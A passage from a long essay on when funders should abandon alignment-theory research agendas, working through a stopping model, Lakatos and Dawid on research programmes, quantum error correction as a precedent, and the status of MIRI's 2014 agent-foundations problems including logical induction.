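But nobody observed which of the abandoned proposals were good. Ganglmair and colleagues prove that the publication record alone can't determine the success rate, because a range of rates fit the record exactly if the starting belief and the costs are adjusted to match. They had to assume that a revision costs the same before and after consensus. With other assumptions and samples, the estimated share of good proposals ranged from 32% to 75%. If the estimate is that uncertain with more than 14,000 finished projects, we can't work out the false-kill rate in alignment theory from its few agendas.

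In simulations, Ganglmair and colleagues also found that overconfidence did more harm than pessimism. The same is true in the example above if the true starting probability is 0.3. A funder who believes it is 0.6 works for 18 years and ends up 3.8 units worse off than one who has it right. A funder who believes it is 0.15 never starts and ends up only 1.2 units worse off. At V = 500, though, either mistake leaves the funder about 3.8 units worse off, so a funder who expects a very large payoff has no general reason to lean towards stopping early.

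### When nobody knows the rate

All of this assumes that the funder knows λ. Suppose a sound agenda is equally likely to have a λ of 0.1 or 0.02 per year, for an average wait of ten or fifty years. After ten years without a breakthrough, the funder's belief that the agenda is sound is about 0.20, compared with 0.14 if λ were certainly 0.1. After thirty years it is about 0.11, compared with 0.02. A long wait mostly rules out a sound, quick agenda, but the agenda could still be sound and slow.

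Supporters can explain any number of years without a breakthrough by assuming a low enough rate. If λ is 0.001 per year, a century without a breakthrough lowers the belief only from 0.30 to 0.28. Altair's reluctance to give a timeline is honest, but without some estimate of the rate, the passing years can't count against the agenda.

The funder can still ask how likely a breakthrough is in the coming year. In the example with two possible rates, that chance starts at 1.8% and falls to 0.3% after thirty years without a breakthrough, although the funder's belief that the agenda is sound is still 0.11. A low rate would explain the lack of a breakthrough so far, but it also makes future success less likely. If V is 100, a funder who knows that λ is 0.1 should stop after 13.5 years, while one who thinks λ is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.02 should stop after 8.6. Uncertainty about the rate can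 therefore keep belief in the agenda higher and still be a reason to end it sooner.

Two rates represent our ignorance only crudely. In *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, written for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Owen Cotton-Barratt argued that when a problem's difficulty is almost entirely unknown, the expected benefits of working on it should often grow roughly as the logarithm of the resources invested. Each doubling of the total effort then adds about the same benefit. The return on one more year keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, so the funder has to stop when it no longer covers the cost. One reader asked why difficulty should follow a Pareto distribution, in which extremely hard problems are fairly common, and whether any set of solved problems shows one. The question is fair, because how much patience is reasonable depends on the shape of the distribution.

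An unknown rate also complicates decisions inside an agenda. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) models a solver who can think up new approaches at a cost. Each approach may be valid or flawed, and the problem itself may be easy or hard. If an approach fails, either it was flawed or the problem is hard. Wu proves that a solver who knows the difficulty never returns to an abandoned approach, while one who doesn't know it does best by alternating between trying new approaches and returning to old ones.

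Suppose each approach has a 50% chance of being valid, and the problem is equally likely to be easy or hard. A valid approach succeeds at a rate of 0.5 a year if the problem is easy and 0.05 a year if it is hard. After five years of work on approach A without a breakthrough, the probability that A is valid falls from 0.50 to 0.30. After five more years without a breakthrough, this time on approach B, it rises to 0.34, because B's failure suggests that the problem is hard, which makes A's failure weaker evidence against A. A funder who wants to kill single approaches should therefore make those decisions reversible, even if the decision about the whole agenda is final.

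### Scoring a proxy

Waiting for a breakthrough is slow, and a funder may be able to judge an agenda sooner with a proxy. If the funder stops every agenda that fails the proxy, two error rates measure how good the proxy is. The false-kill rate is the share of sound agendas that fail, and the missed-kill rate is the share of unsound agendas that pass.

A failure multiplies the odds that an agenda is sound by the likelihood ratio, which is the share of sound agendas that fail divided by the share of unsound ones that fail. If 60% of sound agendas pass and 40% of unsound ones do, the ratio is 0.4/0.6, so one failure lowers the odds from 0.43 to 0.29 and the probability that the agenda is sound from 0.30 to 0.22. A funder with a stopping point of 0.2 should carry on. Stopping after one failure would end 40% of the sound agendas and still let 40% of the unsound ones through.

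The table applies the same arithmetic to some other tests, each with a starting belief of 0.30. The last row treats the 5.4-year deadline as another proxy.

| Test | Sound agendas that pass | Unsound agendas that pass | Belief after a pass | Belief after a failure | False kills | Missed kills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak test | 60% | 40% | 0.39 | 0.22 | 40% | 40% |
| Easy test | 95% | 70% | 0.37 | 0.07 | 5% | 70% |
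| Hard test | 30% | 5% | 0.72 | 0.24 | 70% | 5% |
| Breakthrough within 5.4 years | 42% | 0% | 1.00 | 0.20 | 58% | 0% |

Passing the hard test is impressive, but the test makes a poor kill criterion because most sound agendas fail it too. The easy test is a much better criterion. Most unsound agendas pass it, but when an agenda fails it, the funder can stop with some confidence. A funder could have drawn a strict rule from Altair's dates, requiring a theorem about an actual trained network by the end of 2024. That rule would probably have been a hard test.

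Suppose the rule requires two failures before stopping. With the weak test, two independent failures lower the belief that the agenda is sound to 0.16. The rule would end only 16% of sound agendas, but 64% of unsound ones would survive. These figures hold only if the two results are independent given whether the agenda is sound. If two reviewers share the same training and blind spots, the second verdict adds less evidence than an independent one would.

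The shares in the table are invented, because nobody has measured them for any proxy in alignment theory. Measuring them well enough to distinguish a 60% pass rate from a 40% one, at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, would take about 97 agendas known to be sound and another 97 known to be unsound. A funder can instead work backwards from the belief that would justify stopping. To lower the belief that an agenda is sound from 0.30 to 0.20, a failure has to be at most 0.58 times as common among sound agendas as among unsound ones. If the funder thinks 40% of sound agendas would fail a test, at least 69% of unsound ones must fail it before one failure justifies stopping. People can argue about whether that is plausible even when they can't measure it.

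### What the model leaves out

The basic model assumes that everybody recognises a breakthrough and that unsound agendas never seem to have one. But a theorist can prove a striking theorem about the wrong definition, and colleagues may take it for success. *Undiscounted Bandit Games* (2019) describes later models that can represent this, because even the bad option in them may produce successes, at a lower rate. If unsound agendas produce apparent breakthroughs at half the rate of sound ones, the funder in the first example needs 10.8 years without one before its belief that the agenda is sound falls to 0.2. An apparent breakthrough raises that belief only to 0.46.

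Horner and Skrzypacz compare a case where only successes can arrive with one where only refutations can. In the second case, a lack of news raises belief that the agenda is sound, and work continues until a refutation arrives. Theoretical agendas can receive both kinds of news. If sound agendas have breakthroughs at a rate of 0.1 a year and unsound ones are refuted at the same rate, years without either are no evidence about whether an agenda is sound. Supporters can count the lack of a refutation as some evidence for their agenda, but only if capable people have been trying to refute it.

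Researchers also revise their agendas. Kudinova (2023) studies investment that can turn a bad project into a good one, and finds that belief in the project may settle at a fixed level, so someone may pursue it forever without success. For example, if every unsound agenda has a 2.5% chance a year of becoming sound through revision, and λ stays at 0.1, belief drifts down towards 0.025/0.1 = 0.25 and never reaches the stopping point of 0.2. A funder who accepts these numbers would never stop funding the agenda, so they should ask what evidence supports the 2.5%.

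Colleagues may also be slow to recognize a breakthrough. If they need three years to see that a result matters, then after 5.4 years the funder knows the outcome of only the first 2.4, and its belief should be 0.25. Klein, Marlats and Menager (2026) find that investment can decline and pause when the delay is long enough, whereas without a delay it continues steadily and then stops for good.

Partial results could shorten the wait, but only to the extent that unsound agendas produce them more slowly than sound ones. *Experimentation in organizations* (2022) analyses projects in which people must succeed at an early task before they start the next. If sound agendas complete a first step at a rate of 0.3 a year and unsound ones never do, 1.8 years without that step lower the belief that an agenda is sound from 0.3 to 0.2. If unsound agendas complete it at a rate of 0.2 a year, the wait is 5.4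 years again.

Agendas also compete for the same people. Research reported by INSEAD Knowledge found that the best time to leave an unresolved project hardly depends on its probability of success, as long as that is below about 50%. It depends mainly on how quickly new projects turn up and how quickly success arrives. A funder with a queue of promising theorists should therefore stop sooner than one with nobody else to fund, even if both hold the same belief about the agenda. The failure of one agenda may also make its rivals more likely to succeed. *Never-ending Search for Innovation* (2024) considers a set of projects of which only one can succeed. If three are equally likely and one is ruled out, the probability for each of the others rises from a third to a half. In Wu's model, by contrast, failure can make the whole problem look harder.

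V and λ may change while the work goes on. A theory of agency is worth less if it arrives late, so AI progress can be a reason to stop sooner. If V starts at 50 and falls by about 10% a year, the funder in the first example should stop after 2.4 years instead of 5.4, and would end 79% of sound agendas. Better tools for proving theorems would have the opposite effect. If they doubled λ to 0.2 just as the funder's belief in the agenda fell to 0.2, the stopping point would fall to 0.1, and the funder should continue for about four more years without a breakthrough.

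## Have philosophers of science found a rule for abandoning a research programme?

The breakthrough model needs a success rate, and nobody knows the rate for alignment theory. Philosophers of science have looked for a rule that doesn't need one, asking how to tell research that deserves more time from research that no longer produces new ideas. The best-known answer came from Imre Lakatos.

Lakatos was reacting to Karl Popper, who thought scientists should propose theories that observations could refute. In *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (1968), Lakatos took from Popper the idea that an honest thinker says beforehand what would justify giving up a position, which is very nearly a kill criterion. But the scientists Lakatos admired had not done this. Astronomers knew for decades that Mercury's orbit drifted in a way Newton's theory could not explain. They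 kept the theory until Einstein had a better one, and Lakatos thought they were right to do so.

### A hard core and a protective belt

Lakatos therefore judged whole research programmes, each a series of theories with the same central claims. Researchers treat these claims, the hard core, as beyond refutation. In Newton's programme, the hard core was the three laws of motion and the law of gravitation. These laws alone imply nothing about what anyone will see in the night sky, so astronomers also need assumptions about the planets' positions, masses and speeds. Lakatos called these assumptions the protective belt, because researchers change them and keep the core when a prediction fails. If a planet strays from its predicted path, for example, they look for an unseen body pulling it.

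Any programme can survive this way, so Lakatos judged programmes by what their changes predicted. He called a programme progressive if its new versions keep predicting facts that nobody expected, and some of those predictions come true. Edmond Halley, for instance, used Newton's theory to predict correctly when a comet would return. A programme is degenerating if its new versions predict nothing new, or if the new predictions fail. One of Lakatos's examples was Marxism, whose supporters had expected the first socialist revolution in the most industrialised country and explained only afterwards why it happened in Russia.

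The hard core of agent foundations might be that agency is the same thing in any material, that it has an exact definition, and that people need this definition to build safe AI. Its protective belt would be the particular formalisations. If Solomonoff induction proved a poor model of reasoning, theorists would try another model and keep the core, which Lakatos would accept. But the programme has predicted almost nothing, so it is degenerating by the letter of Lakatos's definition, as was every programme that was still too young to make predictions. A funder can't use the test to find out whether agent foundations is failing or merely young, because applying the test requires already knowing which it is.

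Lakatos's earlier work on mathematics suggests a version that needs no experiments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* recounts the main example, Euler's conjecture that the corners, edges and faces of any polyhedron satisfy V − E + F = 2. A cube with a smaller cube hollowed out of the middle has 16 corners, 24 edges and 12 faces, which gives 4. A mathematician can rescue the conjecture by ruling that hollow solids aren't proper polyhedra, but after enough such rulings it becomes the claim that the formula holds wherever it holds. A better response is to find the hidden assumption in the proof that the hollow cube violates, then look for a relation that covers such solids too.

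Theorists of agency face the same choice. If a definition of optimisation misjudges one of Altair's examples, such as the bottle cap, the theorist can add a clause about bottle caps or find a definition that also handles examples nobody had in mind. A funder could tell which the theorist has done by withholding some examples and checking each new definition against them. This would expose a theorist who only adds clauses for known examples, but not a definition that sorts every example correctly and is still no use to anyone building AI. It also works only if people already agree on how to sort the examples.

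### Lakatos's refusal to set a deadline

Lakatos would not say how long a programme may degenerate before people should leave it. Young programmes often look weak. The kinetic theory, which explains heat as the motion of particles, trailed for decades behind a rival that did not involve particles, and overtook it only in 1905, when it explained Brownian motion, the jittering of tiny grains in a fluid. Lakatos wanted people to protect a young programme for as long as it would count as progressive if its rival did not exist. An old programme can also recover, so he thought no defeat was certain to be final.

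One example comes from Lakatos's own school. In 1974 Peter Urbach, with Lakatos's help and encouragement, argued that the programme explaining group differences in IQ scores by environment was degenerating, compared with the one explaining them by heredity. In 1987 James Flynn showed that scores had risen steeply from one generation to the next. Heredity could not explain the rise, because the later generations were descended from the earlier ones, and the environmental programme became the stronger of the two. A funder who had dropped it on Urbach's verdict would have made a false kill.

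Paul Feyerabend objected in *Consolations for the Specialist* (1970) that such a standard has no force without a time limit, because what looks like decline may be the start of a long advance. But any time limit is open to a slightly different form of Lakatos's own argument against Popper, because a researcher who has waited ten years can always ask why they shouldn't wait eleven.

Feyerabend is right that no deadline can guarantee to spare sound work, but a funder does not need that guarantee. In the breakthrough model, even the best rule ends some sound agendas. The funder stops after ten years because an eleventh would cost more than it is likely to return. Feyerabend's argument does not refute this reasoning, but the reasoning depends on numbers that Lakatos's account does not provide.

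Lakatos replied that Feyerabend had confused judging a programme with telling people what to do. In his view, someone may rationally stay with a degenerating programme, even after a rival has overtaken it, so long as they don't deny its poor record. He thought the records of both programmes should always be public. But he added that people who stay with a degenerating programme will mostly have to work in private, because journal editors should refuse their papers and research foundations should refuse them money.

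According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lakatos meant his standards for appraising research programmes, not for advising grant-makers, and Feyerabend's dilemma is still an open problem. But Lakatos's passage about money does give advice, and it is fairly harsh, though it doesn't say when to stop funding a programme. He admitted that such decisions need common sense and thought people should be able to appeal them.

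The public score is the useful part of this reply for agent foundations. A funder would need a dated record of what each group said it would deliver and what it delivered, and someone outside the group should keep it. Such a record could have included Wentworth's remark that theory might be losing touch with reality if practice fell behind, and readers could then have followed the gap between the two.

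### Believing a theory and working on it

When Lakatos wrote of rejecting a programme, he meant deciding to stop working on it. In 1977 the philosopher Larry Laudan clearly distinguished accepting a theory, which means treating it as true, from pursuing it, which means spending effort on it, and a kill criterion concerns only pursuit.

Cabrera, in *String Theory, Non-Empirical Theory Assessment, and the Context of Pursuit*, lists several ways in which believing a theory differs from pursuing it. People can decide to work on an idea, but they usually can't decide to believe it. Nobody should believe two theories that contradict each other, yet physicists reasonably work on both general relativity and quantum mechanics, which are incompatible in their present forms. People can also pursue an idea that is still too vague to be true or false, and many ideas about agency are at that stage.

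Cabrera argues that scientists often have good reason to pursue a theory they know to be false. Niels Bohr's model of the atom contradicted itself, so its probability was zero, yet it was well worth pursuing. This is an objection to deriving pursuit from belief, for example by requiring a theory to have at least a 10% or 20% chance of being true before anyone works on it. The objection does not apply to the stopping belief in the breakthrough model, because that belief is the probability that the agenda would reach its purpose, and a sound agenda may go through many false theories before it succeeds.

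Philosophers disagree about what makes a theory worth pursuing. Laudan looked at how quickly it solves problems, which alignment theorists could track for their own agendas. Šešelja and Straßer asked how coherent the theory could become. Duerr and Fischer (2025), in *Rationally warranted promise*, weigh the expected gain in understanding against the resources required, as an investor would. One project is better than another if it promises a larger gain for the same resources, or the same gain for fewer.

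In most real choices, the options differ on both counts, and Duerr and Fischer don't think a formula can usually settle such choices. They want knowledgeable judges to weigh qualities such as explanatory power and coherence, and to check that the same weighting gives sensible answers in well-understood cases. Nyrup, whose doctoral thesis builds formal decision models from similar ideas, argues that explanatory power is mainly a reason to pursue a hypothesis, and questions whether it is also a reason to accept one.

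Some projects are worth pursuing because every outcome would be informative. Before experimenters at the Large Hadron Collider found the Higgs boson in 2012, physicists could argue that the search would teach them a great deal whether or not the particle existed. Some questions in agent foundations look similar. Engineers would benefit from either a definition of "optimiser" that a computer can check or a proof that no such definition exists. But a few years of work may well produce neither, and then the funder has learned little.

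A funder would need much the same inputs to apply any of these accounts to agent foundations as to use the breakthrough model. The work on pursuit therefore clarifies the question but doesn't provide the missing numbers.

### Dawid's three arguments

Richard Dawid, a physicist turned philosopher, argued that scientists can be justified in believing a theory, as well as in working on it, without any test of the theory itself. His example is string theory, in which the basic constituents of matter are tiny vibrating strings instead of points. It attracted physicists because it might unite gravity with the other three forces. But it needs ten dimensions of spacetime, and testing it directly would take far more energy than any particle accelerator can produce. It also has around 10^500 possible solutions, and nobody knows which of them, if any, corresponds to our universe. Even so, string theorists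 became one of the largest groups in theoretical physics, and many of them had strong confidence in the theory.

Dawid's book *String Theory and the Scientific Method* (2013) defends three arguments for that trust, which *No alternative to proliferation* (2017) summarizes. The first is that physicists have looked for an alternative and found none. The second is that the theory unexpectedly explains things nobody designed it to explain, such as the entropy of black holes. The third is that earlier theories in the same tradition with this kind of support, such as the Standard Model of particle physics, went on to pass experimental tests. All three are supposed to show that few rival theories remain to be discovered. As *Cosmological Inflation and Meta-Empirical Theory Assessment* (2023) explains, Dawid finds the arguments compelling when at least two, and preferably all three, apply.

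Dawid, Stephan Hartmann and Jan Sprenger gave the first argument a mathematical form in *The No Alternatives Argument* (2015). Let T be the claim that the theory fits all the relevant evidence, including evidence that nobody has collected yet. Let F be the fact that nobody has found an alternative after a serious search. Dawid and colleagues make these assumptions:

- F bears on T only through the number of alternatives that exist, and that number does not depend on how hard the problem is.
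- A larger number of alternatives never makes T more likely, and never makes an empty search more likely.
- Between at least two numbers that scientists consider possible, the larger one makes both T and an empty search less likely.

It follows that P(T | F) > P(T), so the failure to find an alternative supports the theory.

The theorem does not determine how much a failed search for alternatives supports T. Suppose T is equally likely to have few alternatives or many, and its probability is 0.5 if there are few and 0.1 if there are many. Its overall probability is then 0.30. If alternatives are easy to find, a search might come up empty 80% of the time when there are few and 20% of the time when there are many. An empty search then raises the probability of T to 0.42. If alternatives are hard to find, those figures might be 95% and 90%, and an empty search raises the probability only to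 0.305. Nobody can tell from the empty search alone whether there was little to find or the searchers weren't good enough. Dawid uses the argument from past success to fill this gap.

The theorem also implies that finding an alternative to T lowers the probability of T, in the easy case from 0.30 to 0.18. That is below the stopping belief of 0.2 in the first example of the breakthrough model. A funder of an agenda that depends on T could therefore use the discovery of a good rival as a kill criterion, but only if somebody is paying people to look for rivals.

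### The case against trusting string theory

The physicists George Ellis and Joe Silk attacked Dawid's proposal in a 2014 *Nature* article, *Defend the Integrity of Physics*. They saw it as a break with a centuries-old tradition of defining scientific knowledge as empirical. Carlo Rovelli, who works on a rival theory of quantum gravity, argues in *The dangers of non-empirical confirmation* (2016) that people pile up arguments for what they already believe, and that only empirical evidence can correct them. He also points out that string theory does have alternatives, and that any theory lacks alternatives if you make suitable assumptions, but those assumptions may be wrong.

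The record of past success is also open to dispute. General relativity ought to be part of it, but *String theory, Einstein, and the identity of physics* (2021) says that Einstein checked his theory against Mercury's orbit as he developed it, and that there were alternative theories at the time. The first point also affects the argument from unexpected explanation, because Lakatos and his colleague Elie Zahar had counted Mercury's orbit as an unintended by-product of Einstein's programme. Since scholars can disagree about whether such a famous explanation was a surprise, a funder should ask theorists to write down what each idea is for before they apply it to anything else.

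Cabrera thinks both sides confused accepting string theory with pursuing it. Physicists may have good reason to work on the theory without having good reason to believe it, and Dawid's arguments are more convincing as reasons to work on it. Lee Smolin, one of its best-known critics, agreed that it was worth studying and complained mainly that it took too much of the field's attention. A kill criterion for the whole agenda would not settle that complaint, which is about how to divide people and money.

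The early history of string theory shows why a kill criterion should name a purpose. Physicists first developed string theory around 1970 to explain the strong force, which holds atomic nuclei together. Quantum chromodynamics explained it better, and a funder who wanted a theory of the strong force would have been right to stop. Then in 1974 Joël Scherk and John Schwarz found that the mathematics of string theory might describe gravity. Stopping would not have been a false kill, because string theory was never going to succeed as a theory of the strong force, but the funder might have lost something valuable.

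Dawid's arguments give agent foundations little support so far. To argue that only a theory of agency can make powerful AI safe, a supporter would need to know how many capable people have looked for another way, and for how long. Many alignment researchers believe their experiments are another way. To claim unexpected reach, the supporter would need a result that solved a problem it wasn't designed to solve.

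How much past success a research programme can claim depends on which fields count as related to it. In a published dialogue about how a field gets its first paradigm, Alex and Elizabeth discuss Turing machines and Shannon's information theory as models. Alex expects agent foundations to succeed when someone publishes a framework and readers agree that it has cleared up their confusion, even if it makes no new prediction. Alex tells Elizabeth that the field isn't reducing anyone's confusion yet, and concedes that people can feel less confused while their beliefs make no sense. Turing machines and information theory were also on aysja's list, which included no failures to compare them with.

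Lakatos and Dawid both rely on empirical success. Lakatos looks for it in a programme's own predictions, while Dawid also looks for it in related programmes. Critics have questioned the starting beliefs that the no-alternatives argument needs, and *Cosmological Inflation and Meta-Empirical Theory Assessment* quotes Dawid's reply that these are plausible "in a successful research field". Particle physics has a strong claim to be such a field, but agent foundations does not yet. A programme in pure mathematics doesn't need empirical success, since a theorem may show whether its goals are achievable, as Gödel's did for Hilbert's programme, but agent foundations also has a purpose in the physical world.

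### A theory that came before its machines

Quantum error correction shows that theorists can get far ahead of experiment and be right. A quantum computer stores information in qubits, which can be in a combination of 0 and 1. In 1994 Peter Shor showed that such a machine could factor large numbers quickly, if anyone could build one. Physicists including Rolf Landauer and William Unruh doubted that anyone could, because slight disturbances corrupt a qubit. Ordinary computers can guard against errors by keeping copies of each bit and taking a majority vote. But a theorem from 1982 rules out copying an unknown quantum state, and measuring a qubit to see whether it has changed destroys the combination.

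In 1995 Shor found a way around both problems. A simplified version, which handles only flips between 0 and 1, spreads the state over three qubits as a|000⟩ + b|111⟩. No single qubit holds the state, so this does not copy it. The engineer measures only whether the first and second qubits agree, and whether the second and third agree. If the first pair disagrees and the second pair agrees, the first qubit has flipped, and the engineer can flip it back without learning anything about a or b. Shor's full code used nine qubits and corrected any error in one of them. Andrew Steane independently found a seven-qubit code soon afterwards.

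The correcting steps introduce errors of their own, but by 1997 several groups had proved that engineers can still make errors as rare as they like by adding layers of encoding, provided the error rate of each operation is below a fixed threshold. Suppose one layer turns an error rate of p into 10,000p². A rate of 1 in 100,000 becomes 1 in a million after one layer, 1 in 100 million after two and 1 in a trillion after three. If the rate starts above 1 in 10,000, extra layers increase it.

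Experimenters corrected errors on a few qubits from 1998 onwards, but Google did not show until 2024, on a chip with about 100 qubits, that enlarging the error-correcting code lowers the error rate as the theory predicts. A rule that demanded such a demonstration within ten years would have wrongly ended the research.

An observer in 1997 could already have seen several good signs. Sceptics had named an exact obstacle, and theorists had then overcome it within about three years. Separate groups had reached similar results, which gave engineers a target for the error rate. The theory also rested on quantum mechanics, which physicists had been testing for seventy years, so the main question left was whether the noise in real machines would satisfy the theorem's assumptions. The mathematician Gil Kalai later argued that it would not because errors in different qubits would be correlated, a claim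 that experimenters could test.

A funder of quantum error correction could have set a reasonable kill criterion at the start of 1995, such as stopping if nobody found, within three years, a code that corrects an unknown error in one qubit. Some questions in agent foundations are exact enough for a similar criterion. But the field has no tested theory, comparable to quantum mechanics, that would help an observer judge whether the answers apply to real agents.

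## Do solved subproblems show that an agenda is advancing?

Theorists of agency can make their progress easier to check by publishing a list of subproblems. Every few years, outsiders can then count how many the theorists have solved.

MIRI announced such a list on 23 December 2014 in *Our new technical research agenda overview*. The agenda, whose final title was *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), contains fourteen technical problems under six topics. Enough time has passed to check which of them have been solved.

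### MIRI's list after twelve years

Research on realistic world models studies agents that are part of the world they learn about. Solomonoff induction assumes that the predictor is outside the sequence it predicts, and nobody had an equivalent for a predictor that is part of the world it predicts. Such an agent may also have goals defined in terms that its world model doesn't use. If its makers define diamond as an arrangement of atoms, the agent has to find those atoms in a model that may be written in terms of quantum physics.

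In decision theory, Soares and Fallenstein wanted a way to work out what would happen if a deterministic agent did something it will not do. Their example is an agent playing the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Each player gains by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray than if neither does. The copy will make the same move as the agent, but an agent using standard causal reasoning treats the copy's move as fixed and so betrays.

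Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what follows from what you already know. For example, you may have the full plans of a machine but not know where it will drop a ball, because working it out takes too long.

Vingean reflection is reasoning about agents smarter than oneself. An AI that builds a smarter successor can't check everything the successor would do, because if it could, the successor wouldn't be smarter. Formal proof doesn't easily solve this problem. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, an agent that reasons by formal proof can't prove that its own system is consistent, so it can't prove that the system is consistent when a successor uses it either.

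The last two topics are corrigibility and value learning. A corrigible agent accepts correction. A small version of the problem is designing an agent that shuts down when somebody presses a button, but has no incentive to cause or prevent the press. Value learning means getting a machine to learn what people want, for instance from examples. An agent that has learned from scenes of happy people might conclude that people want simple dolls with happy faces, so it has to notice when its examples are ambiguous and ask people what they meant.

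| Topic | Problems listed | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic world models | 2 | Proposed theories, but no settled answer |
| Decision theory | 2 | Open |
| Logical uncertainty | 2 | Solved in principle, by a method too slow to use |
| Vingean reflection | 2 | Partial results |
| Corrigibility | 3 | Open |
| Value learning | 3 | Open as stated, although training on human ratings often works |

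Some of these scores are debatable. Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician with her own research agenda, proposed a formal theory of agents inside their world in 2021 but still treated the problem as unsolved in 2023. In October 2026, jessicata was still arguing that a prominent decision theory is ill defined. Wyeth, in *We are confused about agency* (2026), still finds corrigibility difficult and perhaps confusing.

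Researchers at MIRI published the one solution in September 2016, 21 months after the list. A funder who extrapolated from that pace would have expected all six topics to be solved by the middle of 2025. None of the other five has been solved in the ten years since, although MIRI moved most of its effort to other work during that time.

Solving one subproblem can lower confidence in an agenda if the others all stay open. Suppose a sound agenda has a 40% chance of solving each of six subproblems within ten years, an unsound one has a 15% chance, and the subproblems are independent. The chance of exactly one success is then 19% for a sound agenda and 40% for an unsound one, so seeing exactly one should lower a 30% belief that the agenda is sound to 17%. Requiring at least one success would end only 5% of sound agendas but leave 62% of unsound ones running. Requiring at least three would end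 54% of sound agendas and leave 5% of unsound ones running. These probabilities are invented, but a count of solutions means little without an estimate of how many a sound agenda should have by then.

### What logical induction solved

A count also treats all solutions as equal, and the solution to logical uncertainty shows how much that can hide.

Ordinary probability theory does not allow this kind of uncertainty. If A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Then 1 + 1 = 2 implies that it is a 7, because anything implies a mathematical truth. A perfect reasoner must therefore be as sure of that digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, even if it has never calculated the digit.

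*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) replaced this demand with a weaker one that treats probabilities as market prices. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true, so a price of 50 cents means a probability of 50%. Each day, a theorem prover adds to its list of proved statements, the reasoner sets new prices, and programs called traders buy and sell at those prices. A trader is efficiently computable if it can write down its strategy for day n in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

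A trader's holdings on day n have one value for each way of making statements true or false that is consistent with what the prover has shown by then. The trader exploits the prices if, over all days, these values never fall below some fixed loss but rise without limit. Prices meet the logical induction criterion if no efficiently computable trader exploits them.

For example, if the price of a statement swings forever between 40 and 60 cents, a trader can keep buying at 40 and selling at 60, never risking more than 40 cents while its winnings grow without limit. Prices that meet the criterion must therefore converge. If a statement and its negation cost 80 cents together, a trader can buy both and be sure of $1, without knowing which is true or even what they mean.

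The main theorem is that an algorithm can produce such prices for any theorem prover. The proof merges all the traders into one. Each gets a budget, which limits its losses, and a weight, which keeps the total finite. On day n the algorithm looks for prices at which the merged trader gains at most 2^−n dollars, whatever turns out to be true. Such prices exist because the rules require trades to vary continuously with prices. The merged trader's gains therefore never exceed $1 in total. If any single trader could exploit the prices, the merged trader could too, so no trader can.

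The criterion implies many good properties. In the limit, the probabilities are consistent with one another and with everything the prover can prove. If a fast program can write out a series of theorems, their prices approach $1, often long before the prover proves them. For digits of π that no fast program can predict, the price of "this digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents. A logical inductor, meaning any reasoner that meets the criterion, also learns what its own probabilities are and comes to trust its future beliefs more than its present ones, which is some progress on Vingean reflection.

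The algorithm is far too slow to be practical. It finds each day's prices by trying one price list after another, and even if prices were limited to whole cents, 100 statements would have more than 10^200 possible lists. Garrabrant and colleagues give no exact running time, because it depends on the order in which the algorithm goes through traders and prices.

"Logical Induction" proves that no program can calculate how long a logical inductor will take to recognise a theorem. Suppose a program could take any statement and any threshold below $1, and give a day after which the inductor's price for the statement stays above the threshold if the statement is provable. You could then decide whether any statement is provable by searching for a proof while checking, for every threshold, whether the price is ever below it after the given day. If the statement is provable, you would eventually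 find a proof. If it isn't, you would eventually find such a price, because the price of an unprovable statement converges to a value below $1. But no program can decide provability in general, so no program can calculate these days.

Garrabrant and colleagues call their result a partial solution, as does the shorter *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017). They name four limitations. It is not efficient, and nobody can direct it to focus on one question, such as Goldbach's conjecture. It doesn't explain how scientists come up with a new theory that old evidence supports, as Mercury's orbit supported Einstein's. And it guarantees nothing about what would follow if a false statement were true.

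This last gap matters most for the rest of MIRI's list. An agent choosing between two actions has to consider what would happen if it took the one it will reject. Once the prover has ruled out that action, the agent's beliefs about the action's consequences may be unreasonable. Soares and Fallenstein had thought that a theory of counterfactuals required a theory of logical uncertainty, and they may have been right, but a theory of logical uncertainty was not enough to provide one.

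Garrabrant and colleagues also proposed an experiment in which someone would take a narrow subject and a small collection of fast traders, find approximately stable prices, and see whether the result predicts well.

Later writers have mostly used logical induction to build more theory. *Implications of Logical Induction*, a sequence of explanatory posts, applies it to basic principles of probability and decision theory. In September 2026 a researcher mentored by Richard Ngo began a series proposing two more uses. The first is to define an agent's actions as the events that happen because the agent believes they will, and its goals as likely outcomes that depend on those actions. The second builds on Garrabrant's finding that the order in which the algorithm considers traders can make an agent take $5 when it could have had $10. The series proposes treating that order as one of the agent's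 preferences rather than as a fault.

The same researcher calls logical inductors total overkill. For instance, a logical inductor has to get the nth binary digit of π right by about day n, when a sensible reasoner with limited time would just say 50%. The researcher also knows of no good way to approximate one. Ten years on, the theorem has led to interesting questions about agents, but the practical version its authors hoped for still seems to be missing.

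### Kosoy's longer list

Kosoy has pursued a learning-theoretic agenda since at least 2018, and described its progress in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023). The aim is a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents, with which engineers could prove that a design is aligned as long as their model's assumptions hold. Kosoy starts from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent, which uses Solomonoff induction to predict what its actions will lead to and picks the ones with the highest expected reward. Five key problems remain:

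- No computer can run AIXI, and the known substitutes are too slow or too simple for the real world.
- AIXI does well on average over many possible worlds, but nobody can guarantee that it does well in the one it is actually in.
- AIXI values only what it observes, whereas people care about things they never see.
- AIXI treats itself as having a privileged place in the universe.
- The theory describes ideal agents, and researchers also need to tell which real systems are agents and what they want.

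The guarantee in the second problem is hard to get even in simple cases. An agent guessing a 20-bit password may need about a million attempts, although it only has to learn 20 bits, so having little to learn doesn't guarantee fast learning. Some mistakes are also irreversible, so the agent can't always learn by trial and error.

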